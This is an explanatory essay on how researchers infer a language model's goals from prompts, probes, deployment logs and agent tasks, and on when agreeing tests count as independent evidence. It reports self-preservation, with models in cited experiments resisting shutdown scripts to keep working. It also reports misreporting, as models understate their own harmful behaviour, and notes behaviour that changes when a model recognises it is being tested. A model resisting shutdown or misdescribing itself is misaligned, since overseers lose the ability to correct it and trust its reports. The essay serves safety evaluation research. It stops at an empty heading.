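# Independent evidence about a language model's goals: probes, training data, deployment records and agent behaviour

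## How goals are inferred from a model's behaviour, and why agreeing tests can mislead

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Users soon talk as if it had purposes, saying that it wants the tests to pass or is trying to please. Goal attribution is the more serious claim that a trained system is pursuing a particular outcome, inferred from evidence about its behaviour, internals or training.

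A claim about a model's goal is useful because it predicts what the model will do in situations nobody has tried yet. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) takes the pragmatic view that a system has a belief or desire to the extent that treating it as having one lets an observer predict what it does. On this account, an observer who knows any two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions can make a reasonable guess at the third. If a hungry dog walks past an open cupboard with food inside, for example, it presumably doesn't know the food is there. With animals, the observer can mostly assume the desires, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. With a language model, the observer knows neither the desires nor the beliefs, and the beliefs shift easily with the wording of the conversation, so the paper calls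 the problem "very underdetermined".

Underdetermination can be stated precisely in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm observes an agent's choices and looks for the reward function (the scoring of outcomes) that those choices maximise. Many reward functions always fit. For example, if every outcome gets the same score, any behaviour is optimal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions under which behavioural experiments could in principle identify a single goal: nothing about the environment is hidden, the agent maximises its reward perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer can freely redesign those environments. Language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

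Their own experiment illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B moved through a small maze towards a goal square. When a key opened a door on the way, the model always fetched the key. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its moves off the best path went towards it. The model may have a goal of holding keys, or it may only have learned that keys in mazes tend to matter, and its moves would be the same either way.

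### A model that refuses shutdown

Suppose a user tells a chat model that its operators will switch it off tonight, and the model replies that they should not. The model may value its own survival. It may object only because it is halfway through a task, in which case it would accept being switched off once the task was finished. Or it may be continuing a familiar story, because the conversation opens like the many stories in which machines plead for their lives. Smith and colleagues note that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

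Experimenters can distinguish between some of these readings by changing the situation. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems to fetch one at a time with a command. Partway through, the models received a message that the next call would trigger a shutdown script. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs, meaning they managed to answer further questions anyway. Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but left it at 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the prompt ranked the shutdown above every other instruction.

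Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) reports a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter measure, which counted the model as compliant only if it immediately called the command that would shut it down. The model complied in 7% of episodes in the original set-up and in 84% when the prompt told it beforehand to accept a shutdown. When the prompt stated that the shutdown took precedence over the maths, it complied in all 1,000 episodes. It still complied every time when the message added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, although a drive to survive should have reduced compliance in that case. It also complied every time when the shutdown came after the work was finished. The team concluded that unclear instructions explain the behaviour, but did not rule out a mild preference for survival that the set-up was too noisy to measure.

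A commenter on the post objected that a model which works out that shutdown would block its task is already reasoning towards self-preservation as a means, and that the clarified prompt only shows that the model gives explicit instructions more weight. The reply was that a local inference about one task, together with instruction-following, explains all the data, so the case is no longer evidence of any general tendency. Both sides accept the data from the same thousands of episodes, but they disagree about whether avoiding shutdown to complete an assigned task should count as a goal of survival, and they expect different things of later models.

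The story reading is harder to test, because an experimenter has to rewrite the prompt and cannot be sure what else the new wording changes. *Why Did My Model Do That?* (2026), a report on a series of such investigations, describes careful changes to the prompt or the environment as by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis, but raises the same worry about them. For example, a sentence that says the shutdown takes priority over the maths removes an ambiguity, but it may also reveal which answer the examiner wants. When wording, format or apparent purpose changes a result while the model's goals stay the same, the change is called a framing effect.

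### Prompts, replies and graders

A prompt-based test gives a model written input in a chat or questionnaire format and scores its written reply. The input may be a multiple-choice question about values, a dilemma, or an invented scene in which an engineer is about to delete the model. When there are thousands of free-text replies, researchers usually use an LLM grader, a language model that scores or labels another model's output according to written criteria.

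The criteria describe behaviour because that is all the grader can see. For example, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts pleading, bargaining, stalling, asking for a backup copy, enlisting the user's sympathy and stating a desire to avoid being turned off as "resisting shutdown". It counts staying calm, saying an ordinary farewell and helping with the handover as acceptance. A grader could apply this definition quite consistently and would still give the same label to a model that values survival and to one that is completing a science-fiction scene.

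Researchers often use several test formats because a single one can mislead. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had models play assigned characters and measured six personality traits in three ways. The model rated itself on 18 questionnaire items, chose among fixed options in 30 scenarios that were scored with a lookup table, and wrote free answers to 18 prompts that an LLM grader marked from 1 to 5. Although the formats differ, all three send written text to the same model and collect written text from it, a route we can call the shared text channel. Any general picture of itself or of AI assistants that the model has absorbed from its training text can therefore influence every answer.

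### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Psychologists ran into this problem with questionnaires and rating scales. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. Part of the variation in scores comes from the trait the tester wants to measure, and part, called method variance, comes from the procedure. Examples of method variance include the effects of a rater's general liking for a person or a respondent's habit of agreeing with whatever statements are on a form. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, apply the idea to language models. They write an observed result as the sum of a trait part, a method part and random error, and give sensitivity to prompt phrasing as a leading example of the method part.

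A tester with only one method cannot tell how much of a score reflects the trait and how much reflects the method. Campbell and Fiske therefore ask for at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods, and a table of all the correlations. In one of their examples, a 1937 study of rats, hunger and thirst correlated at .87 when an activity wheel measured both, about as high as the correlation between repeated runs on the wheel. Hunger on the wheel and hunger in an obstruction box correlated at only .48. In another example, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Noise in the word test partly explains the .13, since the test's reliability was only .28, but it doesn't explain the .74.

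The same table for language models might look like the one below, which uses **invented numbers**. Imagine that researchers score fifty models for two goals, staying in operation ("survival") and winning the user's approval ("approval"). They score each goal twice, once by questionnaire and once by watching what each model does with files and commands in a simulated office.

| | Survival, questionnaire | Approval, questionnaire | Survival, office task | Approval, office task |
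|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, questionnaire | – | | | |
| Approval, questionnaire | .75 | – | | |
| Survival, office task | .30 | .10 | – | |
| Approval, office task | .05 | .35 | .60 | – |

In the table, the correlations between the two methods' measurements of the same goal are .30 for survival and .35 for approval. Campbell and Fiske want these to be clearly above zero, and they are, though modestly. They should also exceed the correlations in which both the goal and the method differ, here .10 and .05, and they do. Ideally, they should also exceed the correlations between different goals measured by the same method, but they fall far short of those, which are .75 on the questionnaire and .60 in the office. A model's survival score on the questionnaire predicts its approval score on the same questionnaire far better than it predicts its conduct in the office.

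Most of the .75 correlation between survival and approval on the questionnaire must come from the questionnaire itself. A model that wants to stay in operation might well seek approval, because a popular model is less likely to be replaced. But if that explained the .75, survival on the questionnaire should also correlate with approval in the office, and that correlation is only .05.

The matrix can also show what a flawed test still measures well. If the questionnaire adds the same amount to a model's survival and approval scores, subtracting one score from the other removes that amount. The same is true of the office task. With these numbers, and with all four scores on a common scale, the questionnaire difference and the office-task difference correlate at about .79. The questionnaire would then be a fairly good guide to whether a model wants survival more than approval, even though it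 would be a poor guide to how strongly the model wants to survive.

A researcher who had used only questionnaires would miss all of this. Three differently worded questionnaires about survival might correlate at .80, and the result would look well replicated. By Campbell and Fiske's definitions, this agreement is closer to reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, than to validity, which is agreement between very different methods. They treat the difference between reliability and validity as a matter of degree.

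Zhang and colleagues applied the check to their three formats. Scores for the same trait in different formats agreed more closely than scores for different traits in 68%, 75% and 63% of comparisons on three sets of characters, so the formats pick up something specific to the trait. They add that the check cannot show how much of the agreement comes from the character and how much from the style of the model that plays it. One set consisted of well-known people and fictional figures whom members of the public had already rated. For this set, the scenario choices and the free answers correlated with the model's self-ratings at .80 and .71 on average, but with the public's ratings at only .57 and .52. A shared text channel would produce that gap, but so would imprecise public ratings. The public ratings also covered broader traits than the tests did, so the gap is suggestive at most.

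The correlation matrix can't reveal an error that shifts every model's score by the same amount. If all fifty models were trained on the same stories about machines that fear death, and as a result all sound slightly more attached to life on every test, by the same amount, the correlations don't change. The matrix shows whether tests rank models consistently, but it doesn't show whether any of the models has the goal.

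Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested rather than used, may work this way. A model that behaves differently when tested can do so in every test, and the tests will then agree about how it behaves when tested. In 33% of the non-compliant episodes in the Google DeepMind experiment, Gemini's written reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. After the advance warning, there were fewer non-compliant episodes, and the share rose to 89%. Gemini 2.5 Pro again classified the reasoning, and people checked a sample.

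### Four other kinds of evidence

Researchers have begun to look for evidence of a model's goals beyond prompts and replies, including inside the network. As a network processes text, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, at each layer and word position. Researchers can train a probe, which is a simple and usually linear classifier, to detect a property such as deception from activations. To do this, they need examples in which they already know whether the property is present.

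Training data are the texts, demonstrations and feedback a model learned from. An investigator can try to trace a behaviour to the examples that caused it. If a model pleads not to be shut down, for instance, the investigator can try to find out whether it learned this from novels or from rewards for finishing tasks.

Deployment records are logs of a model's conversations or actions in real use. The users have their own reasons for using the model and mostly aren't testing it. A person or an LLM grader still has to decide what each exchange shows, and when there are millions of exchanges, it is often an LLM.

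In an agentic environment, a model takes a sequence of actions, with tools or in a simulated world, that change the state of the environment. The maze and the shutdown script are both examples. Smith and colleagues see this as an advantage because an agent can be observed doing what it has just denied, whereas in pure conversation speaking is the only way to act. But the model received the maze as a block of text, with one symbol for each square, and the shutdown warning as a written message.

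Investigators seldom know what a model's goals are, and *Why Did My Model Do That?* calls "convergent evidence across decorrelated methods" the closest available substitute. The value of that evidence depends on whether activations, training data, deployment records and agentic environments supply a different method, in Campbell and Fiske's sense, or the same one in another form.

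## What prompt-based tests have in common

To judge whether activations or deployment records supply a different method, we need to know what prompting itself adds to a score. The phrase "shared text channel" covers at least three sources of error. First, a model may have learned from text a description of itself, or of AI assistants in general, and may draw on this verbal self-representation whenever a question touches on its own conduct. Second, the way a question is framed may push the answer one way, whatever the model has learned about itself. Third, the reader who scores the answer, often another language model, may share the tested model's assumptions about what a careful or helpful reply looks like.

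Each error needs its own remedy. Rewording a question many times and averaging the answers will remove much of the effect of wording, but a learned self-description will affect the answers to every version. Human raters can correct for the assumptions of LLM graders, but they still read replies to the same prompts. Campbell and Fiske's matrix can expose a quirk of one questionnaire, but if the same self-description affects answers in every format, the formats will agree, and the agreement will look like validity.

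### Wording and answer options

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about a general principle and then put them in situations where it should apply. One question was whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations. In the matching situation, the model filled the gap in "The nurse walked into the room. What did _ say?" with "she" or "he". Across 23 such sets, the share of answers that followed a given principle differed between the general question and the situations by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

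Some of that movement is reasonable. One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and in one of the situations a car hits two people to save five. A person could easily answer yes to one and no to the other. Another question is whether people in general put looks before money when they choose a partner, which isn't about the model's own preferences. So the 0.37 reflects both framing effects and sensible responses to different facts.

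A cleaner test keeps the questions the same and changes only the permitted answers. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for 24 models by stated preference (which of two values a model ranks higher in the abstract) and by revealed preference (which value its choices favour in concrete dilemmas). When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When models could also abstain in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

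This is probably because abstaining removes weak comparisons from the stated ranking and leaves the preferences that are firm enough to show up in a dilemma. In the dilemmas, many models abstain so often that too few decisions remain to build a ranking. The answer options also affect whether more capable models appear more consistent. Agreement between the two rankings had no clear relation to capability when every question forced a choice, but it was higher for more capable models when they could abstain only in the abstract questions (a rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models).

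"Revealed" also means less here than in economics, where it refers to what people actually buy or do. In these studies a model reads a dilemma and writes which option it would take, so both rankings come from written answers. Even the 0.7 measures only how well one kind of written answer agrees with another.

### Is the model describing itself?

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested self-knowledge as a forecasting task, using nine public evaluations. These cover demographic bias, giving in to a user's objections, factual capability, exploiting flawed scoring, misuse, lying under pressure, and misconduct by agents. The study had twelve entries, drawn from nine models by six developers. Six of the models were small or mid-sized. The others were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and each of these three was entered both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

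Each evaluation has many conditions. In the one about users' objections, a condition is an exam subject, and the model's rate is how often it abandons a correct answer in that subject when the user objects. A forecaster predicts the rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. It scores high if it predicts higher rates for the conditions where the measured rates are higher, and zero if it predicts the same rate for every condition.

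| Source of the forecast | Information given | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Another model acting as analyst | The same measured rates | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | +0.24 |
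| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself, averaged | The exact test questions | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | No question asked | +0.53 |

The rise from +0.04 to +0.24 once the model saw the exact questions doesn't appear to come from self-knowledge, because the same model did just as well when asked how "capable AI agents in general" would behave. If it had been drawing on knowledge of itself, its forecast should have been worse when the question wasn't about it.

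The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model's behaviour better than the target's own answers did. This comparison slightly favours the average, because averaging many answers cancels out individual mistakes. In a fairer comparison that took each model's answers separately, the answers correlated at +0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

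The +0.53 comes from a forecaster that never consults the model. It shows how much of the variation comes from the situations, since some exam subjects, for example, are hard for every model. Blandfort and Pawar also use this forecaster to test what a self-report adds for someone who already knows how other models behave. A self-report based on a description added nothing detectable. One based on the exact questions added a little, with a partial correlation of +0.12 (95% interval +0.05 to +0.20). This is the study's best sign of model-specific knowledge, although a model could also get this result by reading the questions well.

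A null result means little if the model behaves much like other models. The study therefore estimates the model-specific share of behaviour as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was only about 0.04 for factual capability, so a null result there is uninformative. It was much larger for demographic bias and reached about 0.97 for agents' compliance with policy. In the agentic tasks, however, the models saw only the opening state and had to predict a long interaction.

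Some of the poor self-reports look like denial. In an evaluation of misuse under pressure, models gave the same denial in every condition when asked about themselves, but gave graded, somewhat informative answers when asked about AI agents in general. Across the six evaluations in which a high rate is harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rate as 0.15 lower than a generic agent's. They rated their own factual capability higher than a generic agent's. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is descriptive, but the interval (0.11 to 0.19) is well above zero. A model's assurance that it would not do something is therefore weak evidence, and it errs by understating harmful behaviour, which is the error that matters most for safety.

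Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations where the comparison was possible, frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of smaller models, with an interval wide enough to include a real improvement.

### Comparing models with each other

The evidence so far concerns whether a model can predict where it will misbehave. Someone choosing between models needs to know instead whether one that rates itself as cautious is more cautious than its rivals. Earlier studies had found that personality questionnaires are a poor guide to this, but those questionnaires were written for people, and their human vocabulary might have caused the failure. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, removed that possible cause by writing 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too much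 and adding disclaimers that nobody requested.

The 25 models gave stable answers over 30 repetitions, and the answers fell into five traits: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests and had people rate 300 of them. Self-reports correlated with the human ratings at .09 on average. The ratings were noisy, but a perfect questionnaire could still have reached between .55 and .78, so noise doesn't explain the low correlation. The clearest failure was guardedness, which people rated most reliably but which had a correlation of −.14 between self-reports and ratings. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at .40, but its interval includes zero, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words the models wrote (.12).

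A model's questionnaire answers can also disagree with a sample of its replies because the two measure different things. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* by using situational judgement tests. Each test presents a realistic scenario and two courses of action, one of which expresses a trait. They reworded each questionnaire statement as a claim about the advice a model gives, then wrote scenarios to match it, 2,262 in total. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The comparison used only scenarios on which people were divided, so that a model could not follow an obvious social norm.

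The same study found that models tend to recommend the same actions. Average agreement among ten models from different families never fell below 83%, even where people split evenly. Models share behaviour as well as descriptions of behaviour, which fits the high score of the cross-model average in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment. However, the instructions required the models to commit to one action, and the results in *Mind the Gap* suggest that they would have answered "depends" in some cases if allowed.

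### When the grader is another language model

Contreras chose human ratings as the main standard because LLM graders might share a bias with the models they grade. Researchers usually guard against grader error by using several graders, checking that they agree, and not letting a grader score its own developer's models. Contreras took such precautions with a panel of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These precautions can catch one grader's peculiarities, but if all three graders share an idea of a good assistant, they will agree with each other and with any model that describes itself that way.

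There is some sign of this for responsiveness, a broad trait that covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request. Self-reports correlated at .53 with the LLM graders' scores but at only .18 with the human ratings, even though the graders' scores and the human ratings correlated at .59. A researcher who had used only LLM graders would have concluded that models' self-reports of responsiveness are quite accurate.

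The pattern is odd if one underlying trait explains all three measures. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the trait's correlations with self-reports, LLM graders' ratings and human ratings, none of them negative. Self-reports and human ratings should then correlate at *ac*. The product of the other two correlations is *ab* × *bc*, or *ab*²*c*, which cannot be larger than *ac* because *b* is at most 1. In the data, that product is about .32, but self-reports and human ratings correlate at .18. Some factor that human raters don't share would have to link the self-reports to the LLM graders' ratings.

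With only 25 models, though, the shortfall could be due to chance. The difference between .53 and .18 has p = .04 in a single test, without correction for the other traits, and Contreras calls the result suggestive. Length and formatting do not explain it, since the link between self-reports and graders remained after controlling for both. The graders' tendencies are easier to see on verbosity, where their scores correlated with word count at .87, compared with .44 for the human ratings.

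A shared assumption probably matters more when the grader has more to interpret. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked their grader only which of two prewritten actions a reply recommended, and its answers matched theirs on all 100 replies they checked by hand. Deciding whether a reply is responsive takes far more judgment, and deciding whether it shows a wish to survive takes even more. On that last question, human raters may be influenced by the same fiction the model was trained on.

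### Evidence that a model can report on itself

The strongest evidence for self-knowledge comes from comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict small facts about their own answers to a prompt, such as the second character, whether a number would be even, or whether they would choose the wealth-seeking option. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model's accuracy came only from the training examples, the second model should have predicted it equally well. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time.

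A further experiment changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about GPT-4o itself in the training data. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had been relying on a memorised description of itself, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour better.

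But the ability was narrow. The models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a character in their own story. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out its short answer internally and then reads off the property, which would explain why it fails on longer answers. Blandfort and Pawar make a related suggestion about the failures in their own tests. A model can work out a single answer in one computation, but no one computation represents a tendency across hundreds of situations, so the model may have nothing to read off.

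Other researchers dispute whether even the narrow result needs self-access. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that models differ in training data and built-in tendencies, which alone could make a model's own outputs easier for it to predict. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to answer questions about their own behaviour, but each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of itself helped observers predict its behaviour more than explanations from other model families, even when those models were stronger. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports privileged access in frontier models on its own benchmark.

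Models can also describe habits they were never told about. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code or make risky decisions, and the models could then describe these tendencies without examples in the prompt. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tracked such self-descriptions as the models' behaviour changed. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models harmful more broadly, and then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of .79.

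A fixed description of AI assistants could not produce that result. But the self-reports matched the models' behaviour less well after retraining. The average harmfulness of the trivia models fell from .71 to .43, on a scale from 0 to 1, while their self-ratings fell from .62 to .14, so they described themselves as mostly recovered when they were not. The original rise in self-ratings also has more than one possible explanation. The wrong answers may have taught the model to play a villain, and calling itself harmful would be part of that role. Asking the retrained models about AI agents in general, as Blandfort and Pawar did, would help to distinguish role-playing from self-knowledge.

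In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) changed the model's activations directly instead of changing the prompt. Lindsey took the activations that a word such as "bread" evokes, subtracted the average for other words, and added the result to the network while the model answered whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best setting. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models tested claimed to detect one. The prompt was the same in both cases, so its wording cannot explain the difference.

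Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to goals. The experimenter inserted an unrelated word into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model said it was an accident. When the experimenter had injected the matching concept beforehand, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its claim about what it had meant therefore depended partly on a real internal state, even when its explanation was invented.

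*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a model could pass the detection test by noticing only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, and four openly available models often reported these as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) likewise found that large open models could detect an anomaly without reliably naming it, and tended to guess common, concrete words. Neither result necessarily applies to Claude Opus 4.1, which named the injected concept correctly in a fifth of trials and which Singh and colleagues could not test in the same way.

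### How far a common self-description explains agreement

There is good evidence that self-reports of dispositions are mostly generic, at least for the models and behaviours tested so far. A learned self-description may cause this, a hypothesis Blandfort and Pawar favour because the reports are stable, similar across models and about equally accurate for all of them. But a model could produce the same forecasts by reading each question and working out which ones would trip up any assistant. None of the experiments above separates these two explanations, which would require changing only what a model has learned about AI assistants and checking whether its answers on different tests change together.

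Contreras measured the same tendencies in 25 models with direct statements and with short scenarios, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders (an average correlation of −.067). This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that a single self-description is behind every answer, because a model that sounded cautious in one format should then have sounded cautious in the other. How models rank seems to depend heavily on the format.

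A shared description of AI assistants could still shift every model's answers together, and this shift would not show up in correlations between tests. If every model has learned that AI assistants are careful and harmless, all of them will understate their bad behaviour, as they did by 0.15 on average in Blandfort and Pawar's comparison. This error matters most when several prompt-based tests give the same result about the goals of models in general, for example that none of them would resist being shut down.

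## What it takes for two sources to be independent

Two tests can both indicate that a model has a goal because the model has it, or because the same error affected both tests. A useful definition of independence has to exclude agreement caused by shared error but allow agreement caused by the goal, since two accurate tests of the same thing should give the same result.

Conditional independence does this. Two results are conditionally independent given a hypothesis if an observer who already knows whether the hypothesis is true cannot use one result to predict the other. Let H be the hypothesis that the model has the goal, and let E₁ and E₂ be positive results on two tests. The definition requires two equations, in which the vertical bar means "given":

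P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

P(E₁ and E₂ | not H) = P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | not H)

Stegenga and Menon (2017) prove in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that if both equations hold and each result alone makes the hypothesis more probable, the two together make it more probable than either does alone. The size of the gain depends on each result's likelihood ratio, which is its probability if the goal is present divided by its probability if the goal is absent. An observer multiplies the prior odds by this ratio to update on one result, and by both ratios to update on two conditionally independent results.

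Suppose the prior probability that the model has the goal is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. Each test comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the goal is present and 0.2 if it is absent, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4. One positive result makes the odds 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5. A second, independent positive result makes them 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8.

Now suppose that a quirk of wording makes both tests positive 15% of the time, whether or not the model has the goal, and that each test's overall rates are still 0.8 and 0.2. Checking either test on its own would not reveal the quirk. Both tests now come out positive for 15.3% of models without the goal, compared with 4% if the tests were independent. The likelihood ratio for two positives is only about 4.2, and the probability of the goal is about 0.51, so the second test adds almost nothing. A weaker but independent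 second test, with a likelihood ratio of 2, would have raised the probability to 0.67.

Among models that do have the goal, the quirk barely changes how often both tests come out positive. The rate is 64.7%, compared with 64% for independent tests. A researcher who tried the two tests only on models known to have the goal would probably conclude that the tests were independent, so checking for independence also requires models known not to have the goal.

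The same arithmetic applies to reassuring results. One negative result lowers the probability from 0.2 to about 0.06, and a second, independent one lowers it below 0.02. If the same habit of denial makes both tests negative 15% of the time, the second negative result leaves the probability at about 0.06.

### Different instruments, different causes and low correlation

Evidence from different instruments isn't necessarily independent, though people often judge independence that way. Stegenga and Menon give an example from biology. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists reported a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. One of them, Fitz-James, observed it with light and electron microscopes, after fixing the cells in several ways, and apparently even in living bacteria. Most scientists now think the laboratory procedure created it. The microscopes worked on different principles, but all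 the evidence relied on the same technique for preparing samples.

A conclusion can be true even when all the evidence for it passes through a bottleneck of this kind. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could transform one type of bacterium into another. All six came from analysing the same purified material, and critics objected that it might contain traces of protein too small for the chemical tests to detect. The six results were therefore weaker evidence than six independent ones would have been, although the conclusion about DNA was correct.

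Results with separate causes can also fail to meet the definition. In Stegenga and Menon's invented murder case, half the suspects come from La Jolla, and the murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood. Among the others, both figures are 40%. Each clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others. Together, the clues therefore lower the probability from 50% to about 33%. The laboratory tests for hair and blood have nothing in common. The dependence comes from how the features are distributed among the suspects. Stegenga and Menon admit the case is contrived and don't claim such cases are common.

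Independent sources can correlate, so low correlation is also the wrong thing to look for. A newspaper report and a radio report of the same baseball game correlate because both depend on what happened in the game, but they can still be independent evidence about it. In the worked example, a positive result on one test raises the chance of a positive on the other from 32% to 50% even when the tests are conditionally independent, because the goal affects both. If two supposed tests of a goal did not correlate at all across models, at least one of them would probably not be measuring the goal.

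Two sources don't strictly need to use different methods to be independent, either. Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, accept that repeating one method can provide independent evidence if the errors in each repetition are unrelated. Repeating a questionnaire with a language model doesn't meet this condition if a learned self-description affects every run.

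### Does other evidence inherit the error?

Someone who distrusts prompt-based tests might argue that activations, training data, deployment records and agentic environments are no better, because text enters all of them somewhere:

1. Prompt-based tests share an error about models' goals.
2. Researchers build, query or read the new source through similar text.
3. Therefore the new source shares the error.
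4. Therefore its agreement with the prompt-based tests adds little.

Fair evidence supports the first premise, at least for self-reports, which are mostly generic and tend towards denial. The second premise is true to some degree of all four sources, even the maze.

The third line doesn't follow from the first two. Two witnesses don't make the same mistakes just because they both testify in English. Stegenga and Menon make a similar point about background theories. Two microscopes may both depend on wave optics, but this isn't worrying because wave optics is so well established. A shared assumption is a problem only if it is doubtful. We therefore need to know whether the particular error carries over from one source to the other. For example, a model reads both a question about shutdown and a shutdown command as text. Even so, its idea of how AI assistants behave may well shape its answer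 to "Would you resist being shut down?" without affecting whether it runs a shutdown command halfway through a maths task.

Contreras's two text formats, which ranked models in unrelated orders, show that a shared medium need not produce the same errors in ranking.

To support the third line, a researcher would have to show that the two sources' errors correlate, meaning that among models without the goal, the new source tends to flag the same ones as the prompt-based test. This requires models whose goals the researcher already knows. If the goals are unknown, the researcher can change something that should not affect them, such as the wording of a warning, and see whether the results from both sources change together.

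Kuorikoski and Marchionni argue that scientists settle whether sources share errors more by this kind of local experiment than by theory. Neuroscientists long distrusted functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen in the brain, because they did not fully understand its signal. They came to trust it after experiments showed that electrically stimulating a macaque's brain reliably produced corresponding changes in the images.

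But failing to show that errors correlate doesn't show that they are independent. Stegenga and Menon doubt that experimenters can often know that both equations hold. Kuorikoski and Marchionni treat independence as a matter of degree, so each reason to suspect a shared error lowers the weight that agreement deserves. The fact that two sources pass through similar text is one such reason, but not a very specific one.

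The last step of the argument depends on how large the shared error is. The table varies how often the artefact in the worked example makes both tests positive, while keeping each test's overall rates the same.

| How often the artefact makes both tests positive | Probability of the goal after two positives |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.80 |
| 5% of the time | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.59 |
| 15% | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.45 |

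At 5%, the second test is still slightly more useful than the weaker independent test, which gave 0.67. A source can therefore share some of the first source's error and still add a good deal of evidence. At 20%, a second positive lowers the probability below the 0.5 it reached after the first. This happens because every false positive comes from the artefact, so a model without the goal that tests positive once will always test positive again, while a model with the goal sometimes won't.

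### Four points of dependence

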